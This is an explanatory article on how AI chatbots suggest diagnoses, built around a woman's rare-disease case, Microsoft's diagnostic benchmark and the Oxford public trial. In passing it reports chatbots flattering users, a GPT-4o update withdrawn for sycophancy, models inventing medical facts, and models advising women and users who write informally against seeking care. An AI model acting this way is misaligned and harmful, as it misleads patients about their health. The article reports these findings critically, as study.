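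The probabilities come from training. A developer such as OpenAI runs the model over textbooks, journal articles, patients' forum posts and much other text, and adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token better. A model that has become good at predicting how case reports end has in effect learned which symptoms go with which diseases. Later, people or other programs grade the model's replies, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more replies like those that score well. Without that stage, a chatbot might respond to a patient's list of symptoms by adding more symptoms. Newer "reasoning" models also write long notes before they reply, in which they can propose a disease, compare it with the symptoms and drop it if it doesn't fit.

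A chatbot tends to put first the conditions that come first in similar text. Its list looks like a ranking by probability but isn't based on counts of patients. The order is often sensible, since textbooks usually start with the common causes. But doctors write case reports about unusual patients, so rare diseases make up a far larger share of the medical literature than of the cases a GP sees, and a chatbot may rank them too high.

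A search engine returns pages that match the words typed in, and most health pages cover one disease or one symptom. Someone who searches for hair loss, numb legs and incontinence has to read several pages and combine them herself. She may never find the page on HSP unless she already knows the name. Many chatbots now also search the web and add the results to the text the model works from, so the difference between chatbots and search engines is smaller than it used to be.

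Older diagnostic programs used tables. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces them back to a 1968 system for kidney disease. Experts supplied figures for how often each disease causes each finding, and the program used probability theory to update its list after every answer. Some of these programs matched specialists in a single field, but collecting the figures took so much expert work that the programs never spread widely. Many symptom checkers on health websites are simpler and take the user through fixed questions. A program of this kind cannot suggest a disease that nobody entered, but its makers can trace why it suggested one. A language model can name any disease that appeared in its training text, even for a combination of symptoms that no developer anticipated. It can also add false details about the disease that read as fluently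 as the rest of its answer.

### Tesoriere's symptoms as an example

Nobody has published Tesoriere's conversation with ChatGPT, so what follows illustrates what her symptoms suggest, not how ChatGPT replied. HSP affects the upper motor neurons, according to *Hereditary spastic paraplegia*, a guide for clinicians from the NHS Genomics Education Programme. These nerve cells carry commands for movement from the brain down the spinal cord, and lower motor neurons carry them on to the muscles. Damage to the upper neurons causes stiff muscles and exaggerated reflexes, while damage to the lower ones causes limp muscles and weak or absent reflexes.

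| What she typed | Where it points | Fit with HSP |
|---|---|---|
| Inability to walk | Anywhere from the brain to the muscles | Good, but many diseases cause it |
| Locked ankles | Upper motor neurons, if the cause is stiff muscles | Good |
| Exaggerated reflexes | Upper motor neurons | Good |
| Absent reflexes | Nerves outside the spinal cord | Some complex forms only |
| Double incontinence | Spinal cord, or the nerves at its base | Good for the bladder, less typical for the bowel |
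| No feeling below the navel and elbows | Spinal cord, or the long nerves of the limbs | Poor, as loss of feeling is usually mild |
| Epilepsy | Brain | Some complex forms only |
| Hair loss | Outside the nervous system | None |

Losing all feeling below the navel suggests damage to the spinal cord at about the middle of the back, but damage there would not also numb the forearms. Either the damage is higher up, or it affects the long nerves in all four limbs, or the numbness has more than one cause.

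How to interpret her reflexes depends on which report is right. Her.ie lists "no reflexes or hyper reflexes", while Slavin says they swung between the two. If her ankle reflexes were absent and her knee reflexes exaggerated, she probably had damage both in the spinal cord and in the nerves outside it. If the same reflex was absent one week and exaggerated the next, a slowly progressive nerve disease would be a poor explanation, and a doctor would want to repeat the examination.

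About 90% of people with HSP have the pure form, according to NHS Wales, but that form does not explain epilepsy or absent reflexes. So the match depended on the less common complex forms of an already rare disease.

Several other conditions belong on the list. Multiple sclerosis is much more common than HSP in young women and can cause stiffness, numbness and bladder trouble. A compressed or inflamed spinal cord could cause the same symptoms. Vitamin B12 deficiency can damage both the spinal cord and the long nerves, which would explain the mixed reflexes, and it is cheap to test for and treat. Lupus can cause hair loss, seizures and inflammation of the spinal cord, so it could explain more of her symptoms than HSP does. Biotinidase deficiency, a rare inherited disorder in which the body cannot recycle the vitamin biotin, can cause seizures, hair loss and stiff, weak legs, and biotin supplements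 treat it. A functional disorder also belongs on the list. Her hair loss may have been unrelated to her other symptoms, since her doctors suspected her epilepsy medication.

The limp she had as a child favours HSP over most of these. A disease that slowly worsens from childhood is more likely to be inherited than one that starts at 22, but nobody knows whether she told ChatGPT about the limp. On the symptoms alone, HSP was a reasonable entry on a list of perhaps eight or ten conditions. This agrees with Herbert's BBC Wales report, *ChatGPT 'uncovered woman's rare condition' after years of misdiagnosis*, which has the same quotations as mHealthSpot and describes the reply as a list of possible conditions.

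Doctors also diagnose HSP by ruling out other conditions. Ataxia UK's *When Everything Changed* describes how Patrick was diagnosed without a chatbot after he became unsteady and began to fall. His GP referred him to neurologists, who tested him for two likelier diseases, multiple sclerosis and Parkinson's. When both tests came back negative, his doctors kept testing, and a genetic test showed he had SPG7, a type of HSP.

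### Why a chatbot may name a disease that a GP does not

Nori and colleagues argue that language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, and that no single doctor could be expected to master every field. A GP may have read about HSP once as a student and never seen a case. A model's training text probably contains thousands of pages on it, and the model can produce the name as easily as "migraine".

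It also matters that health services treat different parts of the body separately. Tesoriere's hip was a matter for orthopaedic surgeons and her seizures for neurologists, while hair loss would normally start with a GP and might go on to a dermatologist. She described all of these symptoms in one message, whereas a short GP appointment rarely leaves time to cover so many.

A GP and a chatbot are also answering different questions. Tesoriere wanted to know what could cause her symptoms, and a chatbot can list many possibilities without having to act on any of them. A GP has to decide what to do next. Every disease the GP raises may mean a blood test, a referral or a frightened patient, so GPs often leave out very rare ones deliberately. A GP who had thought of HSP might reasonably have said nothing about it until tests had ruled out more common causes.

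### How the wording changes the answer

The model can use only the text it receives and what it learned in training. If Tesoriere had mentioned her clear MRI scan, and the scan covered the right part of the spine, the model would have been less likely to suggest a compressed spinal cord. Herbert reports that in December 2024 she couldn't keep her epilepsy medication down and had more seizures as a result. A model that wasn't told about the medication might attribute those seizures to a worsening disease instead of missed doses. A doctor taking a history would ask about such things, but a chatbot often answers straight away, based on whatever the user has typed.

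Diagnoses that a user states as facts also strongly affect the reply. Tesoriere listed epilepsy although a neurologist had just told her she didn't have it, and "epilepsy" suggests a brain disease more strongly than "seizures of unknown cause" does. Herbert also reports that she had been told she was depressed. If she had added "anxiety and depression" to her list, the reply would probably have given more room to psychological causes, because those words often appear with such explanations in the model's training text. A chatbot can therefore repeat the diagnostic overshadowing that a patient is trying to escape.

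Leading questions work in a similar way. If a user asks "Could this be HSP?", the model calculates each word of its reply from text that already names the disease, so the reply will mostly discuss how HSP fits. "Is this just anxiety?" similarly invites a reassuring reply. A more neutral request would list the symptoms with their dates and test results, then ask what could explain them and which facts count against each explanation.

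Training can make the problem worse. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, so a model trained to get high ratings may learn to agree with the user. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it had made the chatbot too flattering. If a patient has already settled on a disease, a chatbot's agreement may add very little evidence that they have it. Tesoriere doesn't seem to have had HSP in mind when she asked, so ChatGPT's suggestion is more informative than if she had proposed HSP herself.

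Instructions alone can change a language model's accuracy a good deal. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft gave models from several companies detailed directions for working through a case, without retraining them, and the models' diagnostic accuracy rose by an average of 11 percentage points.

### Microsoft's test on difficult cases

Microsoft calls this set of directions the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). It makes one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses tests, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for inconsistencies. Nori and colleagues described the system in 2025, and the journal Science published an updated study on 22 October 2026.

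Microsoft used 304 cases published between 2017 and 2025 in the New England Journal of Medicine, which publishes difficult and instructive patient histories. Each test began with a summary of two or three sentences, and the doctor or AI system had to ask for everything else. A separate language model answered the questions using the full case file. If someone ordered a test that the real doctors had not done, this model made up a plausible result. Another model graded the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as correct because the patient's treatment would have stayed much the same. The researchers also estimated the bill at American prices, including $300 for each visit.

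In the 2025 version, the comparison group was 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked only on the 56 newest cases. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, chatbots or other online medical sources, partly because they might have found the published cases. For the 2026 version, Microsoft also reported results for doctors who could use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The later costs and the score for GPT-5 alone come from the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026).

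| Version | Who or what made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Doctors without references | 20% | $2,963 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o alone | 49% | $2,745 |
| 2025 | o3 alone | 79% | $7,850 |
| 2025 | MAI-DxO with o3 and a spending limit | 80% | $2,396 |
| 2025 | Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 86% | $7,184 |
| 2026 | Doctors with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| 2026 | GPT-5 alone | 79% | $8,409 |
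| 2026 | MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83% | $5,430 |
| 2026 | MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 81% | $2,241 |

Most of the lead over the doctors comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone scored about 43 points more than doctors with references, and adding the panel of imaginary doctors raised the score by only four more. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) also reports that much of the improvement comes from better underlying models. The panel did more to control spending, because plain GPT-5 ordered a large number of tests.

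Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO's investigations cost less than the doctors'. According to the figures in the Chinese report, this was true only when the system had a spending limit. Without one, it cost about $700 more per case than doctors with references.

In one case, plain GPT-5 went wrong by anchoring on a patient's weak legs, much as a doctor might. The patient had been falling for months and also had bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 pursued nerve diseases, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. Tesoriere's case also began with bad legs and symptoms elsewhere in the body, so a model that scores well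 on average could still have given her a poor answer.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because general practitioners do not normally solve such cases alone. Their job is to recognise that something is wrong and refer the patient to specialists, but no specialists or hospital teams took part, a limitation that Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) also raises. Lack of time does not explain the low scores, since the doctors in the 2025 version had no time limit and spent about 12 minutes on each case. References helped, as doctors without any scored 22% in the later version, but they closed only a small part of the gap.

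For patients like Tesoriere, the more serious limitation is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives, where the system finds a disease in someone who has none. A GP sees such people all day, and the usefulness of suggesting a rare disease depends on how many of them there are.

Microsoft partly answered this by testing 325 emergency department cases, which were more typical. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and the doctors 47%, a lead of 33 percentage points, down from 47. The lead would probably shrink further in general practice, where the right decision is often to ask the patient to come back in two weeks if they're no better, which earns no marks in this kind of test.

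Microsoft designed the test, built the system and ran the comparison, so results from an independent group would be more convincing. The researchers did take precautions. Doctors reviewed 508 of the answers given by the model that held the case files and found none that gave away the diagnosis. The developers also set aside the 56 newest cases until they had finished the system, which then did as well on them as on the older cases. Most of the 56 were published after the tested models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. That safeguard is weaker for later models, whose training text may include cases that were new in 2025.

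### Tests on emergency patients and rare diseases

Another study, published in Science in April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They gave it text from the charts of 76 patients at different points, from arrival in the emergency department to admission. In the early stages, when the notes were shortest, the model gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in about 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for the doctors, according to a Science news report quoted by Human Progress. That is a difference of roughly nine to 13 of the 76 patients.

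The researchers also used 143 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Across the reasoning tasks, the model's responses included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, M3 Global Research reports. Including the right disease somewhere in a response is easier than committing to one answer, as Microsoft required, but it is closer to what ChatGPT did for Tesoriere, who only needed HSP to be on the list. M3 Global Research also cites a 2026 paper in JAMA Network Open in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, the same fault as in the scurvy case.

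*AI-Powered Neurogenetics*, the study closest to Tesoriere's illness, gives less encouraging results. It put 90 questions about six inherited nerve and muscle disorders, including two types of HSP, to three versions of ChatGPT and to Google's Gemini. The questions covered diagnosis, inheritance, genetic tests and care. ChatGPT did better than Gemini, but all the models had significant gaps in diagnostic accuracy and invented facts at a rate the researchers found concerning. They concluded that neurologists and geneticists should supervise any use of these tools. A model can therefore name the right rare disease and still be wrong about which gene to test or how likely a patient's children are to inherit it.

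The ChatGPT versions in that study, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are all old now. GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT in July 2025, when Tesoriere probably asked her question. If she used it, the fairest figure from Microsoft's test is GPT-4o's 49%, though the model could ask questions and order tests there, while she seems to have sent a list of symptoms. People who ask a chatbot today are likely to get a better answer than she did. GPT-5.5, the most recent model reported in Microsoft's tests, did best along with GPT-5, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But o3 and GPT-5 scored almost the same when used alone, so a newer model is not always much better on cases like these.

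All these tests supplied the facts in medical language. Results were much weaker in the Oxford trial, where members of the public described the symptoms themselves.

### Choosing a treatment

Diagnosis may be the part of a doctor's work that language models do best. In The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), the doctor Andrew Parsons argues that doctors are still better than AI at weighing treatment options. This makes sense because a diagnosis in a published case has one accepted answer, which a developer can use to train and test a model. The best treatment depends on the patient's other illnesses, the risks she will accept and what her local hospital can offer, and good doctors may disagree about it.

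The Boston study suggests the gap is smaller than this implies. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also did well at deciding how to manage patients' care, and often outperformed doctors. But the model made these decisions, too, from written information. A model can do well on such a case without having to find out that a patient lives alone, hates hospitals or stopped taking her last prescription. Microsoft's study did not assess treatment, so it cannot settle the question.

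Most of the decisions after Tesoriere's diagnosis are of this kind. Botox injections can relax stiff muscles, for example, but some people with weak legs rely on that stiffness to stand. Someone has to examine her and watch her move before deciding whether to inject any muscles, and which ones.

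## What happens when members of the public ask a chatbot about symptoms

In the Microsoft and Boston studies, the models worked from facts that doctors had collected and written down. A person at home has to decide what to mention, put it into words and judge the reply. University of Oxford researchers tested this with 1,298 people. Those who used a chatbot were no better at choosing where to seek care than people who looked things up in their usual way, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

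### How many people ask

More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and about one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million people, do so each week, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). These figures suggest that a typical user who asks about healthcare does so on only one or two days a week. The better-known figure of 230 million, from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, counts people who ask about "health and wellness", which may be a wider category. Later in 2026, OpenAI put the weekly number above 300 million, Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports.

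These figures are worldwide and include people who want to understand a blood test, plan a diet or dispute an insurance bill. Fewer people must be describing an unexplained symptom, but OpenAI has not said how many. The company also calculated the totals from its own records while promoting its health products.

British surveys give very different answers depending on the question:

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
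|---|---|---|
| Healthwatch England, November 2025 | Using chatbots for health advice | 9% of men, 7% of women |
| Confused.com, January 2026 | Using AI for self-diagnosis | About 60% |
| King's College London, March 2026 | Ever using a chatbot instead of a GP or other NHS service | 15% |
| YouGov, July 2026 | Turning to AI first for health information | 8% |

King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) is the most useful of these because it separates people who used a chatbot instead of the NHS from the 25% who used both. YouGov found that search engines (26%), health websites (23%) and health professionals (17%) were each a more common first choice than AI. Both surveys used online panels, which probably include too many people who are comfortable with technology. The Confused.com figure, reported in DJS Research's *Six in ten UK adults use AI for self-diagnosing health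 conditions*, comes from an insurance business and is very different from the rest.

### Why people ask

Convenience (46%) and curiosity (45%) were the most common reasons in the King's survey, while 39% had not been sure that their problem was serious enough for a GP and 25% had been waiting too long for NHS services. *AI in NHS care* (2026), a review of what patients told Healthwatch, England's official patient champion, includes similar accounts. One person turned to ChatGPT because the earliest appointment was 12 days away, and another because they were struggling to get a diagnosis from their GP.

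Tesoriere's reason for asking a chatbot, that doctors had already seen her and blamed her symptoms on anxiety, is not among the ten most common in the King's survey. The closest is discomfort about discussing the problem with a professional, which 10% chose. The evidence that women turn to chatbots because doctors don't listen comes mostly from individual accounts.

The Times' *'ChatGPT listened when my GP didn't'* (2026) describes Katie, a 28-year-old teacher who had found sex agonising since the birth of her daughter in July 2023. She says that when she finally saw a GP, the doctor told her this was just what happens after having children. "I felt so ignored and so awful," she said. ChatGPT replied that her situation must be stressful and listed possible causes, which put her at ease, although she knew the sympathy was programmed. The published summary of her story doesn't mention a diagnosis,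 so it is evidence of how the two conversations felt to her, not of which was medically better.

The Times article describes Katie as part of a majority because 53% of 1,000 British women surveyed said they would use a free AI tool for medical advice. That figure doesn't show how many had actually used one. The survey also came from Intimina, which sells women's health products. The Independent's *Many seek health advice from AI chatbots and social media* (2025) reported a Healthwatch England poll in which slightly more men than women used chatbots for health advice.

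A woman who feels dismissed by her GP may not get fairer advice from a chatbot. ThePrint's *Women are asking ChatGPT for health advice* (2026) describes research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which several models, including GPT-4, recommended less care for female patients and more often suggested that they treat themselves. Messages with typing errors, slang or uncertain phrasing, which a frightened person typing on a phone may well send, were also 7% to 9% more likely to get advice against seeking medical care.

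### The Oxford trial

The Oxford researchers recruited adults across the UK between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The results drew attention as a preprint in 2025, and Bean, Payne and colleagues published them in the journal Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that could arise at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the best response. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios avoided specialist terms but included details that didn't matter, so volunteers had to work out which details were relevant.

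Each volunteer imagined being the patient and chose which service they needed, a decision doctors call triage. The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. Volunteers also named every condition that had influenced their choice. This second answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, even if they also named wrong ones.

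The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it replies. The fourth, a control group, could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each volunteer completed up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group.

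The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The control group's scores below come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model named one while talking to a volunteer | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Volunteer's final answer named one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | 47% |
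| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Volunteer chose the right service | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | About 43% |

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, while people using them did so in about a third. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious conditions the doctors had marked as warning signs.

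The fall was smaller for choosing a service, from an average of 56.3% to less than 44.2%, partly because the models were not very good at this either. A volunteer who always followed GPT-4o's choice would still have been wrong about a third of the time. All four groups tended to think the problem was less urgent than it was, and the chatbot users were not clearly more cautious than the control group. This gives some reason to doubt that chatbots will overload hospitals with healthy people, but they also did not correct the dangerous tendency to underestimate urgency.

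The doctor Helen Salisbury compared the result to a drug that works in a test tube but not in a patient. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, also wrote that chatbots talking to real people reach the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases, but that figure is how often the volunteers wrote down a relevant condition. The chatbots mentioned one about twice as often.

### Where the conversations went wrong

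In about a quarter of cases, no relevant condition came up in the conversation, although the model could name one when given the whole scenario. In roughly another third, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition but the volunteer's answer did not include one.

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the volunteer's opening message left out information that the model needed. In seven of those 16, the volunteer mentioned more symptoms later, either in reply to the model's questions or without being asked.

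One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema from bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency treatment. Two volunteers described this to GPT-4o in nearly the same way, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with bright light. One got a reply that it might be a migraine or tension headache, with a suggestion to try a dark room, water and painkillers. The other volunteer, the only one to mention that the headache came on suddenly, got advice to go to an emergency room at once.

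"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Bean may be right, but one pair of conversations can't prove it, because GPT-4o may reply differently even to identical messages. Either way, the first reply was poor, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis however it starts, and a doctor would have asked how quickly the pain came on.

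When the chatbots mentioned the right condition, they usually mentioned wrong ones too. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of those were on the doctors' list. The volunteers' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have worked almost as well. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, was surprised by how badly the chatbots did with people. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) reports that the right diagnosis often came up at some point, but the volunteer no longer took it seriously by the end of the conversation.

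Some of the models' replies gave people good reason to doubt them. In two conversations the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the volunteer gave more detail. Another reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. One chatbot gave a British volunteer part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

Volunteers also made mistakes. Several asked leading questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But a few, despite having no medical training, noticed that the chatbot had misunderstood them, corrected it and reached the right answer.

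### Objections to the trial

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were all out of date by the time Nature Medicine published the results. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests but doubt that this would help users much. They compared each model's score on exam questions about the same conditions with the volunteers' results, and the two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of the volunteers using it succeeded.

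This is good evidence that exam scores are a poor guide to how well a chatbot helps the public, but weaker evidence about new models, which differ from GPT-4o in conversational behaviour as well as knowledge. A model that reliably asked how quickly a headache began would avoid some of the failures in the transcripts.

The volunteers were also pretending to be patients, as StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) puts it. They received £2.25 each, and nothing happened to them if they were wrong. Someone in real pain would probably write more, read the reply more carefully and keep asking questions. She could also answer questions about her own body that a short scenario doesn't cover. But the volunteers had a clear written account of the illness, while real patients have to produce one themselves, often while frightened. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the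 distance between a patient's experience and a written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, which can be most of the work of diagnosis. In an older study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

So it is hard to tell whether acting made the chatbots look worse or better than they would with real patients. Acting may also have affected the groups differently. A volunteer with nothing at stake might accept the chatbot's first reply, while a volunteer in the control group who searched the web had to read and compare several pages.

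The scoring may also have favoured the control group. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so people who listed more conditions were more likely to include a correct one. This could explain part of the control group's lead in naming conditions, but not why chatbot users did no better at choosing a service, where they could give only one answer.

For patients like Tesoriere, the most important limitation is that the scenarios covered common conditions with recognisable symptoms. Bean and colleagues warn that results might differ for rare diseases. A search engine can find the NHS page on gallstones, but a chatbot has more to add when no single page covers the patient's symptoms. The scenarios also gave each patient's medical history in a few lines, and the student with the headache had no long-term illness, so none of the volunteers had to summarise years of hospital visits and conflicting diagnoses.

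### Newer models and real patients

Other researchers have found the same weakness in how people use chatbots. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues asked members of the public where they would seek care before and after using a tool. Their accuracy hardly changed with a language model (54.8% to 54.2%), but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with a good symptom checker. The symptom checker probably contains less medical knowledge than a language model, but it asks fixed questions, so its users don't have to guess which details to give.

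Chatbots could ask more questions too. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Americans brought their own health questions to two AI systems. An ordinary one asked a clarifying question in 8.0% of its first replies, and one designed to seek more information did so in 87.7%. People rated the second system as more helpful and better suited to their situation, but these ratings do not show that its answers were more accurate. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant, which is free to use, is better than earlier models at asking for relevant context and recognising when care is urgent.

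Most of the newer tests of medical conversation use a language model to play the patient. Their results are mixed:

- In *MedPI* (2026), GPT-5 and other OpenAI models scored higher than their rivals on core medical competence, but still well below what the researchers considered safe.
- In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), models often failed to ask about past illnesses. DeepSeek-V3 left this out of 95% of consultations, and even the best model on this measure left it out of about 62%.
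- In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), doctors in specialist training solved 48% of 60 difficult cases and the models 27%. The doctors also needed fewer exchanges, about seven on average compared with twelve.

The last result is the reverse of Microsoft's, where the models easily beat the doctors. The tests used different cases, models and doctors, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But Microsoft's models could order tests and get precise findings from a case file, while the models in *MedRoundsQA* had to question a patient, which may be why they did worse against the doctors.

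However, a chatbot that does well with simulated patients may still fail with real people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the volunteers, and the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the volunteers had. They also did well and badly on different scenarios than the volunteers did.

Some 2026 research involved real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) took place in a Boston primary care clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in China of a chatbot for patients on their way to a specialist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one that local people had helped to design. These studies can show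 whether a chatbot is useful as part of a health service, but they are weaker evidence about people using ChatGPT alone at home.

*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* comes closer to ordinary use. It covers 116,890 sessions from 2025 on Symptomate, a free public website where people could choose between a fixed questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. The logs record users' symptoms, the advice they got and what they intended to do next. They don't include a doctor's diagnosis to compare with the advice, so readers can't tell from them how often it was right. A trial listed on Syfrah is designed to compare people using the Chinese model DeepSeek with people using a search engine, much as the Oxford researchers did.

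None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with the models people now use, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed. It probably has to some extent. If newer models ask better questions, fewer conversations should fail because of details the user left out. There is less reason to expect people to have become better at choosing from a list of suggestions, unless chatbots now explain more clearly which one is most likely and why. A new trial would also need a different kind of control group, because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above their results.

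### How Tesoriere's situation differed

The complaint about old models hardly applies to Tesoriere, who probably used GPT-4o herself. Unlike the volunteers, she had lived with her symptoms for years and had a strong reason to read the reply closely. Her message also included findings she had probably learned from doctors. About half of the opening messages the Oxford researchers examined were incomplete. Hers was too if she left out her childhood limp, and the results of *AIPatient Arena* suggest that a chatbot might not have asked about it.

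The volunteers had to decide whether they needed medical help, and most chose the wrong service. Tesoriere had been in and out of hospital and already knew that something was seriously wrong. She needed the name of a disease to ask her doctors about. For someone in her position, the Oxford finding that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations matters more than the volunteers' score of about a third. The 65.7% figure would probably be lower for a disease as rare as HSP.

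She still had to pick the right condition from several, which the volunteers did badly. She wasn't sure of her choice, but she had a GP to check it. If she had picked the wrong disease, the GP might have talked her out of it, or a genetic test could have come back negative.

In the King's survey, 76% of those who had used AI for health advice said that it had at some point encouraged them to see a professional, but 21% said they had decided against seeking professional care because of something a chatbot told them. They made up about 9% of all the adults surveyed. Some of them must have had minor complaints and saved a GP an appointment. Others may have been wrongly told that their symptoms were harmless, and the survey doesn't show who was in which group.

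## How doctors test a suggestion that came from a chatbot

Tesoriere's GP agreed that HSP was a "plausible reason" for her symptoms. When a patient suggests a rare disease, whether the idea came from a chatbot, a relative or a magazine, the GP has to decide if it fits the symptoms, if something more common or more urgent fits better, and if it is likely enough to justify a referral or a test.

### What the GP checks first

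The GP needs to take the history again, because the chatbot had only what the patient typed. For HSP, the useful questions are when the trouble started, whether it has steadily worsened and whether any relative has the same stiff walk. The GP also has to find out which items on the patient's list she feels and which a doctor has found. "Exaggerated reflexes" in a neurologist's letter is much better evidence than the same words in a patient's description.

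A GP can check for damaged upper motor neurons in a few minutes by tapping the knees and ankles with a small hammer, bending the legs to feel for stiffness and stroking the soles of the feet. Stroking the sole usually makes a healthy adult's big toe curl down, but the toe tends to rise if the upper motor neurons are damaged. *Evidence of Dual Molecular Diagnosis of a Young Male Patient* lists this response among the main signs of pure HSP, along with strong reflexes and stiffness in both legs. Anxiety does not make the toe rise, so this finding is a good reason to doubt an anxiety diagnosis. But multiple sclerosis and a compressed spinal cord can also cause it, so it isn't enough to diagnose HSP.

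Some of the symptoms Tesoriere typed into ChatGPT can also signal an emergency. When numbness, weak legs and loss of bladder and bowel control appear together for the first time, something may be pressing on the spinal cord or the nerves below it. A GP should send that patient to hospital the same day, whatever the chatbot suggested. Tesoriere had already spent months in hospital, where doctors had scanned her, so her GP had more reason to consider a disease that develops slowly.

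### Why most such suggestions are wrong

Doctors have a saying about the base rate, "If you hear hoofbeats, think of horses not zebras", meaning that a common disease is a more likely explanation than a rare one. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) quotes Dave deBronkart, a cancer survivor who writes about patients' use of AI, as saying that some patients have told him they turned out to be zebras. But an invented example shows how few of the people to whom a chatbot suggests a rare disease are likely to have it.

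Suppose 100,000 patients have similar complaints and 20 of them have a particular rare disease. All 100,000 describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which names the disease for 80% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A GP then examines everyone who got the suggestion and looks for a sign that is present in 90% of those with the disease and 2% of those without it.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it | Share who have it |
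|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 20 | 99,980 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot names the disease | 16 | 4,999 | 0.3% |
| GP also finds the sign | 14.4 | 100 | About 13% |

The chatbot in this example correctly suggests the disease for 16 of the 20 patients who have it, and wrongly suggests it for only one in 20 of the people who don't. Even so, 4,999 of its 5,015 suggestions are wrong, because far more people don't have the disease than do.

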